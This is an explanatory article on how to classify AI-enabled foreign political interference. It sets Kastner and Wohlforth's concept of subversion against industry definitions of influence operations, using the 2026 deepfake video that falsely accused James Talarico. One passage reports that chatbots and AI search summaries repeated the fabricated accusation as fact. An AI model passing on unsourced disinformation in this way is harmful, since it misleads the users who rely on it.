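# Foreign subversion or influence operation: how to classify AI-enabled political interference

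## What is the disagreement over the name about?

States have meddled in one another's politics for centuries, and some now use artificial intelligence (AI) to write propaganda, run fake accounts and fabricate video. Most researchers, companies and officials call such an effort an *influence operation*, meaning an organised attempt to affect an audience or an outcome for a specific purpose. Many add that it must be deceptive. The historian Jill Kastner and the political scientist William Wohlforth use an older word, *subversion*, for hostile action by a state inside a rival's domestic politics, meant to weaken the rival or to change its policy or regime. A fake video from the last weeks of the 2026 American midterm campaign shows how far the two descriptions overlap and where they differ.

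### The Talarico video

James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a US Senate seat in Texas, was running against the Republican Ken Paxton. He had taught at a middle school in San Antonio from 2011 to 2013. In September 2026 somebody opened an X account in the name of one of his former pupils, a real person who had no part in it. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP concluded that the operators had copied the pupil's Facebook page to build the profile and its early posts, according to *干擾美國期中選舉 俄羅斯特工植入深偽影像* (洪, 2026), which drew on an analysis by two researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank.

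On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, the account posted two videos in which a young man claiming to be a former pupil of Talarico falsely accused him of sexual assault in 2012. The real former pupil told Lead Stories by telephone the next day that he was not the man on screen, that Talarico had never abused him, and that the clip was "very bad AI" (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). An online detection tool rated the two videos 99.1 and 99.8 percent likely to be AI-generated, but the former pupil's denial is better evidence than any score.

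The clip spread regardless of its quality, and NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) traced how. Fifteen accounts shared the post at once, and Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, flagged all of them as bots. About twelve hours later, three X accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves. Other accounts then shared those posts in replies to politicians and journalists. The threat intelligence company Alethea counted roughly 857,000 views of one of the two videos in 24 hours. By late on 21 October, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones, and the other two had removed their posts.

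The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* gives the same figure as more than 850,000 people, which overstates the audience because one user can account for several views. The article also reports that on the morning after the release, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked several AI tools if anyone had made such an accusation against Talarico. Two chatbots, Gemini from Google and Copilot from Microsoft, passed on the invented story. AI Overview, the machine-written summary that Google places above its search results, did the same, although the sources it cited did not mention the claim.

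Chatbots do not always fail in this way. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported an August test in which popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from foreign states and did better than search engines. AI summaries above search results did worse. The October failure most likely happened because the claim was only a few hours old. There was no authoritative rebuttal yet, a gap that researchers call a data void, so the chatbots had little to draw on except the claim.

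Within a day, several research groups had tied the videos to Storm-1516, their name for a Russia-linked group that stages fake whistleblower videos. Storm-1516 had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz in 2024, when he was the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

Talarico beat Paxton on 3 November (CBS News, *James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats*, 2026). *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler, 2026) reports that he is the first Democrat to win a Senate election in Texas since 1988. His victory is weak evidence about the video's effect, because nobody knows what his margin would have been without it. The result also doesn't undo the harm to the people whose names the operators use. A second video from the same weeks attributed invented claims to Haya Akbik, a former intern of Sherrod Brown, the Democratic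 Senate candidate in Ohio. "It's my name, it's my reputation," she told the Associated Press, in a story MPR News published as *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

### The words investigators use

An operation is *covert* when its sponsor stays hidden or can deny responsibility, and *overt* when the sponsor puts its name on the work, as a foreign ministry does with a press release. Because these terms describe the sponsor rather than the content, the operation behind the Talarico video was covert even though everyone on X could watch the video. The same story can spread both covertly and overtly. In the Russian playbook that Linvill described to NPR, a claim first appears on a fake site or an anonymous account, and then state media, bots and paid influencers spread it.

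*Propaganda* is communication that aims to win people over to a political cause. It can be true and open. *Disinformation* is a narrower term for false material that someone spreads knowing it is false. A person who believes a falsehood and passes it on spreads *misinformation*. The people who made the Talarico video therefore produced disinformation, while a voter in Houston who believed and shared it spread misinformation. Gemini's answer was also misinformation, since nobody at Google meant to deceive anyone.

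A *persona* is an identity that an operator assumes. Some personas are invented. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to create seven fictional reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories under their names. The Texas operators stole a living man's identity. That gave them a better story, since he really had sat in Talarico's classroom, but he was also able to deny it.

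*Synthetic content* is text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. The definition covers Storm-1516's Talarico video whether the group altered real footage or generated the whole clip. Linvill says the group typically films real actors and swaps their faces with AI, while Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, judged that AI had likely generated this video. The term also applies regardless of whether the content is honest or who paid for it. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Republican Party's campaign arm for the Senate, released a video with a computer-made Talarico. The fake Talarico read out old social media posts and appeared to admire them. IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico* reported that the committee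 put its name on the advertisement and an "AI GENERATED" label on the screen, though critics called the label easy to miss.

An *AI-enabled operation* is a political operation that uses AI for at least one task. This definition is broad enough to include the video about Brown, which Farid called a "fairly low-tech fake", as well as the one about Talarico. The chatbots' answers probably do not count as part of the operation's use of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations article says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or benefited from them by chance. If it was by chance, the operators used AI to make the video, and Google's and Microsoft's products spread the claim without anyone in Russia planning it.

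*Attribution* means establishing who is behind an operation, and with what confidence. In the Talarico case, attribution has three links of unequal strength.

- From the video to the group. Linvill found that the accounts sharing the new material had shared earlier Storm-1516 material, and the format matched the group's habits. The Associated Press settled on the word "likely".
- From the group to the Russian state. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, notes a public attribution to Russia's military intelligence. That finding predates the Texas video, so its bearing on the video depends on the first link.
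- From the state to a decision. Classified American assessments concluded that the Kremlin had authorised an online influence campaign around the midterms, according to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), which relays a New York Times report of 18 September. But the videos in that report came from another Russia-linked network, Operation Overload. Approval of a campaign is not proof of an order for one particular video a month later.

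洪 reported that a week after the video appeared, the US government had not publicly named a culprit. The federal cybersecurity agency, which had exposed Russian videos in earlier elections, did not answer the Associated Press. Neither did the Russian embassy, which has previously denied interfering in American elections.

### What each name tells you

To call the Talarico video an influence operation, an investigator needs to know what people did. People built a false identity, fabricated an accusation, and used bots and large accounts to spread it to voters during an election. All of this was visible within about a day.

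If the people behind the account turned out to be political consultants in Dallas, and every other detail stayed the same, it would still be an influence operation. It could not be subversion in Kastner and Wohlforth's sense, because no state would have acted against a rival. Their definition specifies who acted, against whom, and for what purpose, but not the method. A government that secretly paid a foreign party leader could also be engaged in subversion, even with no video and no audience.

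"Influence operation" and "subversion" may be related in much the same way as "poisoning" and "assassination", in which case much of the disagreement goes away. Poisoning is a method, while assassination is the killing of a public figure for political reasons. Most poisonings are not assassinations, and most assassinations don't involve poison, but some deaths are both. Nobody argues over which word is correct, because coroners and prosecutors use the words for different purposes.

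The choice of name still matters because an agency, a law or a company's public report usually has room for one main term, and that term shapes what its staff look for and whom they expect to act. The usual phrase, "influence operation", doesn't identify an actor, so investigators already add an adjective. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, does this in the title of its report *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections*. With "aligned", Graphika suggests a link to Moscow without claiming that Moscow gave the order, whereas "subversion" has no built-in way to make that distinction.

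Officials also use a third word, *interference*, but not always in the same sense. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, told reporters in October that he saw no sign of foreign "interference" but "a pretty robust influence environment". He meant that foreign states were trying to influence voters, not tampering with the voting machinery. Many governments would call the Talarico video foreign interference because their definitions cover covert and deceptive conduct of any kind.

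### Four tests for a term

Comparing the names fairly requires a standard other than taste. Four tests seem reasonable, and the Texas case shows why each is hard to pass.

One question is whether the term covers the cases that matter. A fake video from a Russian network clearly belongs. Iran's seven invented reporters presumably do too, although their stories went to small and medium-sized news outlets around the world rather than to voters in one rival country. The Dallas consultants are a harder case. Their video would damage the candidate just as much as the Russian one, but a term that requires a foreign state would exclude them. That exclusion might be a defect, or it might be the reason for having a separate word.

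A term also has to exclude ordinary politics. Parties, lobbyists, charities and embassies all make organised attempts to affect audiences toward specific aims, and a democracy could not function if they stopped. The Republican committee's advertisement is a hard case. It was synthetic and hostile to the same man, and some viewers may well have taken it for real footage, but it came from a domestic party that put its name to it. Lisa Kaplan, the founder of Alethea, told NPR that she had come to see Russia as "essentially a dark money PAC", an American campaign group that hides its donors. If an experienced investigator finds foreign operations and domestic campaigning that similar, a definition has to specify how they differ.

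The disagreement is also about evidence. Investigators at companies and universities see accounts, posting times, shared files and sometimes payments, but they rarely see the orders behind an operation and almost never the reasons for it. Linvill thinks Russia's main issue is always Ukraine. Himes spoke of an effort to create chaos. Kaplan thought late posts of this kind aim to affect turnout by stirring up anger or fear. Himes and Senator Mark Warner also described a classified report that shows Russia opposing candidates of either party who have backed Ukraine. These readings are compatible, but they are inferences, and the strongest support for them is secret. Any term that depends on a sponsor's aim needs a rule for how much inference is enough.

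The last test is whether the term points to a sensible response. X acted within about two days, citing violations of its rules, and did not first have to prove anything about Russia. Copies were still circulating a week later, some with hundreds of shares. Sanctions, expulsions or a public accusation from Washington would require identifying the state responsible. For chatbots, the Council on Foreign Relations article recommends that AI companies make their products flag thinly sourced claims, which would be equally good advice if the video had come from within the United States.

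These tests conflict. Requiring a particular sponsor or aim helps keep party advertisements and embassy press releases out of the category, but it also gives investigators one more thing to prove, often in the last two weeks before a vote.

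## What do Kastner and Wohlforth mean by subversion?

Kastner and Wohlforth took up the subject after Russia interfered in the 2016 American presidential election. Wohlforth recalled that he was "stunned" by the interference but Kastner did not find it unexpected, in a lecture covered in The Dartmouth's *Political Economy Project hosts 'Great Power Subversion' lecture* (2025). To compare 2016 with earlier centuries, they needed a concept that could cover both a Russian cyberattack and a bribe to an Athenian orator, so they defined subversion by its sponsor, target and purpose rather than by the technology used. The wording of their definition has changed since 2020 in ways that affect which cases count.

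### How the wording changed

- Wohlforth (2020), in *Realism and great power subversion*, compared subversion in different settings. He found fairly little between great powers at peace, much more between great powers at war, and the most frequent and violent kind against weaker states. On his university web page, Wohlforth glosses the word as "malicious meddling in domestic affairs".
- In July 2021 Kastner and Wohlforth published an essay in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, "A Measure Short of War". They called subversion "secret, active, and transgressive" and sorted its methods into three levels.
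- Their 2025 book has the same main title. On its first page they define subversion as "hostile, unwanted action" within a rival's borders that aims to weaken its authority or alter its policies, according to Martial Fanga Agbor's review, Strategic Studies Quarterly's *A Measure Short of War*. The publisher's shorter version, in Oxford University Press' *Subversion*, is "domestic interference to undermine or manipulate a rival". In his lecture that January, Wohlforth spoke of acts that seek to undermine the "accepted authority" of another great power.
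- Kastner, in *It's dictators, not democracies, that are vulnerable to subversion*, kept "hostile, unwanted action" in late 2025 but specified that one state acts on a rival's territory and means either to weaken that rival or to change its foreign policy.
- In March 2026 she called it "targeted, hostile action by a state on the territory of its rival", with the same intent. The wording comes from Massari (2026), in *A Measure Short of War*, a profile of Kastner for Harvard's graduate school.

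The most important change is that the later definitions drop secrecy, the first of the three adjectives in the 2021 definition. Kastner also replaced "unwanted" with "targeted", which describes only what the sponsor does. This is probably an improvement, because "unwanted" leaves unclear who has to object. In the 1870s, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck used a press campaign and bribes to encourage the French public to keep their republic. French monarchists would have resented his help, but many republicans might have welcomed it.

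Bismarck's campaign also fits poorly with the phrase "accepted authority", because France was already a republic and he was supporting the existing order. Yet Kastner told Massari that the case perfectly illustrates how subversion can work at low cost. The versions of the definition that mention weakening a rival or changing its policy fit her example better.

Kastner's recent definitions mention only foreign policy, while the book's definition covers policies in general. A state that secretly campaigned against a rival's carbon tax would meet the book's definition but perhaps not hers. Wohlforth's explanation of why states use subversion favours the broader definition, since he told his audience that a sponsor makes big gains by manipulating a target's "domestic policy" in its own favour.

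Kastner's definitions also allow a wider range of sponsors. Wohlforth's article and the book's subtitle are about great powers, whereas Kastner's definitions require only a state and a rival, so they cover Iran subverting the United States as well as the United States subverting Nicaragua.

### Three levels of method

In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, Kastner and Wohlforth rank methods of subversion from the mildest to the most violent. Level 1 is propaganda and open endorsement. In his lecture, Wohlforth gave the American example of Radio Liberty, a station founded during the Cold War to broadcast to the Soviet Union. An older example is from autumn 1796, when Pierre Adet, the French minister to the United States, published letters under his own name in a Philadelphia newspaper, attacking George Washington's government and hoping to help Thomas Jefferson become president. Two years later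 Congress passed the Alien and Sedition Acts, which Wohlforth described as a defence against French influence through Jefferson's party.

Level 2 covers covert disinformation, forgery, fake personas and secret funding. Athens and Sparta secretly paid orators to sway public opinion. Bismarck used a slush fund, known as the reptile fund, to buy journalists and whole newspapers. The Talarico video would be Level 2 if a state was behind it.

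Level 3 consists of violence and sabotage. Philip II of Spain first tried to recover England through marriage negotiations and alliances. When those failed, he backed Catholic uprisings and plots to overthrow or assassinate Elizabeth I, and she supported the Dutch rebels fighting him. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly flew weapons to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, until Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a plane and captured crew member Eugene Hasenfus, a former US marine.

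A single campaign can use methods from several levels. When the CIA and Britain's MI6 overthrew the Iranian prime minister Mohammad Mosaddegh in 1953, they planted newspaper stories and bribed politicians, and the operation ended with soldiers and tanks in Tehran.

The ranking includes sabotage, but sources disagree about whether Kastner and Wohlforth count it as subversion. According to The Wall Street Journal's *A Measure Short of War Review*, they distinguish subversion from sabotage and espionage. But Kastner lists sabotage among the methods of subversion in her 2025 article, and she did so again when she spoke to Massari, who also lists assassinations and paramilitaries. Her own lists are better evidence of what she means than a reviewer's summary.

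Still, *Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025) makes a good argument for separating subversion from sabotage. It holds that subversion manipulates people and institutions into doing what the sponsor wants, while sabotage makes them work worse. The paper classes disinformation as subversion when it shifts opinion and as sabotage when it degrades the flow of information that people depend on. Likewise, election interference is subversion when the sponsor manipulates the outcome and sabotage when the sponsor degrades the process.

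That distinction is clear in theory but would have been very hard to apply in Texas. The operators could have wanted to cost Talarico votes, to make voters distrust whatever they saw, or both, and the video would have looked the same. Kastner and Wohlforth don't need to know which purpose the operators had, because their definition accepts either.

### What the sponsor has to want

A sponsor can aim to weaken a rival, change its policy or change its regime. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2017 that Vladimir Putin had the first aim and wanted "to undermine public faith in the US democratic process". Adet wanted to change policy by getting a president who would lean toward France and away from Britain, and he did not object to the American constitution. Philip II wanted to change the regime, with a different monarch and a different church.

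"Changing the regime" has to be read a little broadly to cover Bismarck's French campaign, in which he tried to prevent a change. He thought a restored monarchy would endanger the newly unified German state. It would be odd to count a plot to install a king but not a plot to keep one out when the sponsor's reasons and methods are the same.

Lennart Maschmeyer, a scholar of cyber conflict, drew a similar distinction from the literature on intelligence. In *A new and better quiet option?* (2023), he separates strategies of manipulation, erosion and overthrow, which correspond closely to changing policy, weakening a rival and changing its regime. This overlap is some evidence that the three aims are useful categories beyond Kastner and Wohlforth's book.

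"Hostile" implies no moral judgment in this definition. Kastner regards subversion as a morally neutral instrument of statecraft, and she counts any subversion that prevents a war as "a huge success". The word applies to both the CIA in Tehran and Russian military intelligence, which limits its use as an accusation but helps in comparing cases.

### What the short version gets wrong

Kastner and Wohlforth define subversion more broadly than its common summary, "covert, non-violent erosion of institutions", suggests. Their mildest level includes open endorsement, and their most severe includes killing. The sponsor also doesn't have to erode any institution. If Russia attacked only candidates who support Ukraine, and wanted nothing except less American aid to Kyiv, that policy aim would be enough for the attacks to count as subversion.

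The phrase fits other writers' accounts of subversion fairly well, which may explain the confusion. Maschmeyer, writing for War on the Rocks, describes subversion as an instrument that promises to bring an enemy down from within, "stealthily and without using force". *Subversion Inc* (2022), an article about the private espionage industry, defines political subversion as an organised activity that deliberately and surreptitiously seeds the decay of legitimate political institutions.

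Subversion, as Kastner and Wohlforth use the term, can continue during war, although their title may suggest otherwise. Library Journal's *A Measure Short of War* summarises their concept as beyond diplomacy but not war, which is accurate if "not war" refers to the kind of act, not when it happens. For Kastner, conventional war means organised armies using conventional weapons, so somebody who takes a bribe to open the city gates to an invading army takes part in subversion during a war. She rejects the idea that states abandon diplomacy for subversion, and then subversion for war. "In reality, these tools stack," she told Massari, adding that subversion always accompanies war. Wohlforth's 2020 finding about great powers at war is consistent with this view.

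### Does subversion have to be secret?

Kastner and Wohlforth have given grounds for both answers. In 2021 they called subversion "secret". In 2026 Kastner separated it from diplomacy, which she described as "transparent and not covert". On her account, a government can address the public in a rival country and still be practising diplomacy, as long as it doesn't act covertly there. By that standard Adet's letters were diplomacy, even if they were improper.

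But the essay's Level 1 includes this sort of open endorsement. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly, the book's taxonomy also separates overt from covert operations, and the podcast Keen On introduced Kastner as a specialist in subversive activities "both covert and overt". American military usage is equally broad. In *Helping the Army Special Operations Forces understand subversion*, Waller quotes a Defense Department definition that covers any action designed to undermine the strength or morale of a governing authority, and reads it as including both open and covert action.

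The CIA secretly funded Radio Liberty until the early 1970s, when Congress began funding it openly. If subversion must be secret, the station stopped subverting the Soviet Union at that point, even though it kept broadcasting much the same programmes from the same studios in Munich.

After the Cold War the issue became a political dispute. Non-governmental organisations began "doing overtly what the CIA had done covertly", as Kastner put it to Massari, such as training journalists and supporting civil society. Between 2003 and 2005 the "colour revolutions" brought Western-leaning governments to power in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, and Moscow saw a campaign of subversion moving toward it. Kastner finds this reaction understandable but doesn't call it right. If subversion has to be secret, this open work doesn't count and the Russian complaint fails. If it doesn't have to be secret, the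 answer depends on which of these groups Western governments were paying and what those governments hoped to achieve, and it may be uncomfortable.

The easiest fix is to treat secrecy as typical of subversion but not necessary. The definition would then cover all of Kastner and Wohlforth's examples, but it would barely distinguish subversion from a hostile speech by a foreign minister. The requirement that subversion be "transgressive" could separate the two instead, so that a state subverts whenever it breaks the rule against meddling, openly or not. However, governments disagree about what that rule forbids, and Russia and the United States would list quite different violations.

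A more workable reading requires the sponsor to hide its identity, money or role in at least part of the campaign. Radio Liberty then counts as subversion until the early 1970s. A report on Russian state television counts if it repeats a story that Russian operatives planted under a false name. Investigators can at least look for a hidden sponsor, which they can't do for a breach of a norm that nobody has agreed on.

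This reading fits the word "secret" and Kastner's contrast with diplomacy, but it excludes purely open endorsements, which the essay counts as subversion. No interpretation fits both passages, so anyone who uses the concept has to choose one and state which.

The kind of secrecy also matters. Rovner and colleagues distinguish *clandestine* operations, in which the adversary notices nothing wrong, from covert ones, in which only the sponsor is hidden. Political messages can hardly be clandestine, because people must see them to be persuaded. A secret payment to a party leader can be both clandestine and covert.

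### Intent and effect

Kastner's definition requires "the intent of" weakening a rival or changing its policy, so a failed attempt is still subversion. She applies the term to Philip II's plots, which failed so completely that he resorted to the Armada. She also applies it to the Reagan administration's years of trying to remove Daniel Ortega from power in Nicaragua, and points out that he is its president today. Her third example is Russia's 2016 campaign. She thinks it also largely failed, if its goal was to weaken the United States or shift its foreign policy, because exposure led to better cybersecurity and new institutions.

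By the same rule, it was not subversion when Gemini and Copilot repeated the accusation against Talarico. This may have harmed him as much as some of the bots did, but neither Google nor Microsoft was trying to weaken the United States.

Defining subversion by its effects would make the concept nearly unusable, because the effects are hard to measure. Kastner compares Bismarck's bribes to fertiliser, which can make the difference even though a farmer can't always tell how much it mattered. Historians have had about 150 years to study those bribes, but an election official has only days to assess a new case.

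A drawback of this definition is that someone has to establish intent, and damage is poor evidence of it. In 2016 a train derailed in India and 151 people died. Rovner and colleagues recount that the railway minister later alluded to sabotage and the prime minister spoke of a conspiracy directed by Pakistan. Forensic reports then ruled out explosives as the cause of the fractured track, and investigators did not file a charge sheet. A government that infers a hostile state's involvement from the harm can easily make this kind of mistake, especially if a foreign culprit would be convenient.

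### Other scholarly meanings

Maschmeyer told Lawfare that the literature has no clear definition of subversion. His own is quite different from Kastner and Wohlforth's. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, he defines it as exploiting vulnerabilities to "secretly infiltrate a system of rules and practices" and then using that system against an adversary. The system may be a political party, a ministry or a computer network. Traditionally, a spy joins an institution, gains influence there and uses that influence to harm the state the institution serves. A hacker does something similar with software. In his later book, *Subversion*, Maschmeyer argues that the method usually disappoints its users because they can't get speed, intensity and control at once.

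Maschmeyer therefore defines subversion by its mechanism, whereas Kastner and Wohlforth define it by its political purpose. For Maschmeyer, a hacker who secretly takes over a power station's controls and shuts it down is engaged in subversion, whatever the political effect. Kastner and Wohlforth would call this subversion only if a state meant to weaken a rival. Adet's letters could count as subversion only under Kastner and Wohlforth's definition, since he infiltrated nothing. Maschmeyer's usage has also narrowed. In 2021 he listed sabotage among the effects of subversion, but in 2025 he and his co-authors distinguished the two.

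The political scientist Melissa Lee uses "subversion" for something more physical. In her book *Crippling Leviathan*, a hostile government works through local proxies to weaken another state's authority over its own territory, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's summary. New Books Network describes the typical case, in which enemy governments empower insurgents, creating territory that nobody governs. Elizabeth's support for the Dutch rebels comes close to this, but a fake video about a Texas Senate candidate doesn't, because it doesn't reduce the Texas government's control over its territory.

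Some definitions are closer to what most people now call an influence operation. Andreas Krieg of King's College London, quoted by a reviewer for the CIA (2024), confines subversion to exploiting "vulnerabilities in the information environment" below the threshold of war, with plausible deniability. His definition excludes Philip's assassins and the Contras' weapons. *Understanding Russian Subversion* (Radin, Demus and Marcinek, 2020), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines subversion as "activities intended to influence a target country's domestic politics". Alone, this definition would cover a good deal of ordinary embassy work. Kastner and Wohlforth exclude most of that work by requiring hostility toward a rival.

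### Criticisms of the book

Agbor, who reviewed the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, offers the most detailed criticism. He praises the framework's clarity but thinks Kastner and Wohlforth concentrate on leaders and great powers and neglect grassroots movements, smaller states and non-state actors. The definition covers smaller states, since it refers only to "a state", so that criticism applies only to the book's choice of history. Leaving out non-state actors is a real gap, though, because a billionaire or private intelligence firm that secretly attacked a foreign government's legitimacy without state backing would fall outside the concept, however much damage the attack did.

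Agbor also finds the treatment of democracy and subversion Western-centric, particularly on Russia and China. Kastner and Wohlforth can partly answer this with their examples of Western subversion, which include Radio Liberty, the coup in Iran and the Contras. The criticism is stronger for open democracy assistance by Western states, because whether it counts as subversion depends on whether the definition requires secrecy.

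His remaining objection is that the concept risks oversimplifying 2016 by obscuring America's own political dynamics. He seems right about the concept's limits. It describes the foreign sponsor's conduct but explains little about the citizens who believe a story or the domestic accounts that spread it for their own reasons, so it can't explain on its own why the 2016 operation found an audience.

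### Five elements

Kastner and Wohlforth's descriptions of subversion can be turned into a test with five elements: a state sponsor, a rival state as target, action inside that rival's domestic politics, a hostile aim, and concealment. They don't present these as a checklist, and some elements are firmer than others.

- *A state sponsor.* Kastner's definitions name a state outright, so the requirement is firm, although writers on private espionage would drop it. What remains open is how closely the state must direct the work. Bismarck's paid journalists clearly acted for him. During the American War of Independence, by contrast, a petty criminal sabotaged British naval shipyards in the deluded belief that he had the full backing of the American envoy in Paris, as Rovner and colleagues tell it. A volunteer who merely imagines his orders shouldn't count.
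- *A rival state as target.* This is firm in the text but vague at the edges, because rivalry comes in degrees and allies meddle too. The target also has to be a state. A government that harasses its own exiles abroad is doing something else, unless it also means to weaken or steer the country that shelters them.
- *Action inside the rival's domestic politics.* The disputed part is Kastner's phrase "on the territory". Read literally, it would require an agent or at least an object to cross the border, and an operator who posts on X from Moscow would escape. Her own examples rule this out, since she treats Russia's online campaign of 2016 as subversion. Radio Liberty, which Wohlforth cites, sent its Cold War broadcasts from outside the Soviet Union. The phrase makes better sense if it refers to where the action is supposed to take effect. Rovner and colleagues reason similarly about hacking,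 where the attacker may be abroad but produces the effects inside the target's systems. On this reading, though, territory excludes very little. A critical article in a foreign newspaper can also take effect inside a country, and only the other elements keep it out.
- *A hostile aim.* Weakening the rival, changing its policy or changing its regime will do, and success is unnecessary. Scholars who separate sabotage from subversion would remove some cases of weakening. The harder difficulty is the practical one of inferring the aim from outside.
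- *Concealment.* This is the most disputed element, for the reasons that Radio Liberty and Adet's letters bring out. It requires the sponsor to hide its identity, money or role in some part of the campaign.

An operation that meets all five elements is subversion on any reading of Kastner and Wohlforth. If one of the first four is missing, it isn't subversion in their sense, even if it is illegal or harmful. An operation that lacks only concealment is open to dispute, because the 2021 essay counts it as subversion and Kastner's later contrast with diplomacy does not. If nobody can establish who paid for a video, the right entry under "state sponsor" is "unknown" rather than "absent", and the classification has to wait.

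## What does "influence operation" mean to researchers and AI companies?

The American military used "influence operation" for its own work before technology companies used it for their adversaries' work. In 2009 Eric Larson and six colleagues at RAND published *Foundations of Effective Influence Operations*, a study for the US Army. They found no agreed definition in the Army or across the armed services, so they wrote one. They defined influence operations as the coordinated use of diplomatic, informational, military, economic and other national capabilities to foster attitudes and decisions among foreign audiences that "further U.S. interests and objectives".

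Read literally, this definition means that only the United States can run an influence operation. It also doesn't require deception. Larson and colleagues include clandestine work, but they also include press officers, who lose their credibility if they lie, and they draw some lessons from commercial advertising and American election campaigns. They use "influence operation" as a neutral term, much like "marketing".

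### From the army to Facebook

By April 2017, calling something an influence operation had become an accusation. *Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017), written by three people who worked on Facebook's security, treated "information operations" and "influence operations" as the same thing: actions by governments or organised non-state actors "to distort domestic or foreign political sentiment", usually for a strategic or geopolitical end. This definition no longer required a state sponsor or a foreign audience. The paper also distinguished these operations from false news, because people who invent news stories may only want clicks, whereas the organisers of information operations mainly have political goals.

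Facebook later loosened the wording. Gleicher (2019), in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, described "coordinated campaigns that seek to manipulate public debate". A 2021 Facebook threat report described efforts to "manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal", but did not restrict the goal.

In *How Do You Define a Problem Like Influence?* (2019), Wanless and Pamment reviewed the terms that industry, governments and the media were using. They found no common terminology, thought many of the definitions caused problems for practical policymaking, and argued for a broader definition. In their editorial for the same journal issue, *From Our Guest Editors* (2019), they called the overlapping terms a symptom of a weak understanding of the problem.

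Yet their editorial describes influence operations as the work of "agents of foreign powers" who want to undermine democratic societies, although it adds that non-state actors seem to be copying the techniques. That description is closer to what Kastner and Wohlforth call subversion than to a broad definition. If two specialists in the terminology use both a broad and a narrow sense in one journal issue, officials and reporters probably do so often.

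### Carnegie's broad definition

Wanless and three co-authors later wrote *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?* for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The paper (Yadav, Riedl and colleagues, 2023) defines influence operations as "organized attempts to affect an audience or an outcome toward a specific aim". Advertisers, activists, celebrities and governments all run them. Examples include a billboard for a fast-food chain and a government's polio vaccination drive.

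This definition is so broad that calling something an influence operation is not a criticism. Yadav and colleagues therefore add three criteria for deciding whether a democracy should accept an operation.

- *Transparent origin.* The audience should be able to see who is behind the message. An operator fails by hiding a source of funding, or by posing as a local while working for a foreign sponsor.
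- *Quality of content.* The information should be accurate, complete, timely and coherent.
- *Call to action.* Operators may ask the audience to do something peaceable. Calls for violence or hatred are less acceptable.

An operation is acceptable only if it meets all three criteria. Spreading true information is still unacceptable if the sponsor is hidden, as is spreading false information under the sponsor's own name.

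One of the paper's cases is the Bush administration's campaign for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign fails on origin because a Pentagon office reportedly planted news items in foreign media through outside firms and, after the invasion, the American military secretly paid Iraqi newspapers to print articles its troops had written. It also fails on content because George W. Bush and three senior officials made false claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction or links to al-Qaeda on at least 532 occasions.

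Yadav and colleagues are inconsistent about whether anyone lied. In the main text, they write that it remains unclear whether the officials knew the claims were untrue, but in their summary of the case, they describe much of the material as knowingly false. This doesn't affect their verdict, because the second criterion concerns only the accuracy of the information.

The third criterion is harder to apply. Yadav and colleagues record that the campaign mostly asked people to support the American government and military, but they don't say how acceptable that was. Supporting a government is peaceable, but in this case it meant supporting an invasion.

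Under Kastner and Wohlforth's concept, only part of the same campaign could count as subversion. The Rendon Group, a public relations firm, reportedly set up and managed an Iraqi opposition movement that sought to overthrow Saddam Hussein. If it did so for the American government and kept that role hidden, this work meets all five elements of the test for subversion. Bush's speeches to American voters don't qualify, however misleading they were, because their audience was his own public.

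The paper's other two cases are climate change denial in the United States and the 2019 election campaign of India's governing party, the BJP. Both are domestic, and both fail the criteria. Yadav and colleagues don't work through a borderline case that passes. One would have been useful, because nearly every election campaign leaves out inconvenient facts and so could fail a strict reading of "complete".

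### Definitions that require deception

AI companies have chosen a narrower meaning. An early version appears in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Georgetown University, Stanford University and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The paper applies the term to any "covert or deceptive" attempt to change what a target audience thinks. It states that the message can be true and that anyone can be the sponsor. One of its examples is a set of fake personas that Facebook linked to Brazilian lawmakers, President Jair Bolsonaro and two of his sons.

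OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) similarly describes covert influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by actors who conceal their identity or intentions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names the methods instead. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes influence operations as coordinated efforts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes through "fake personas, fabricated content, or deceptive amplification".

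Facebook's parent company, Meta, bans "coordinated inauthentic behavior". Its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy defines this as a particularly sophisticated deception in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or look authentic. An earlier version also required the operators to "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". Meta has deleted that condition, so its reviewers no longer need to establish a political aim, but the company's security page still has the older definition.

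Meta also used to have a category called "government interference" for networks it could attribute to a government. The current policy keeps only "foreign interference", which Meta defines by whether the operators are in a different country from their target audience. That definition would exclude a Russian intelligence officer who ran fake accounts from Houston to influence Texas politics, but would include someone in Canada who targeted Texans as a prank, if the network were sophisticated enough.

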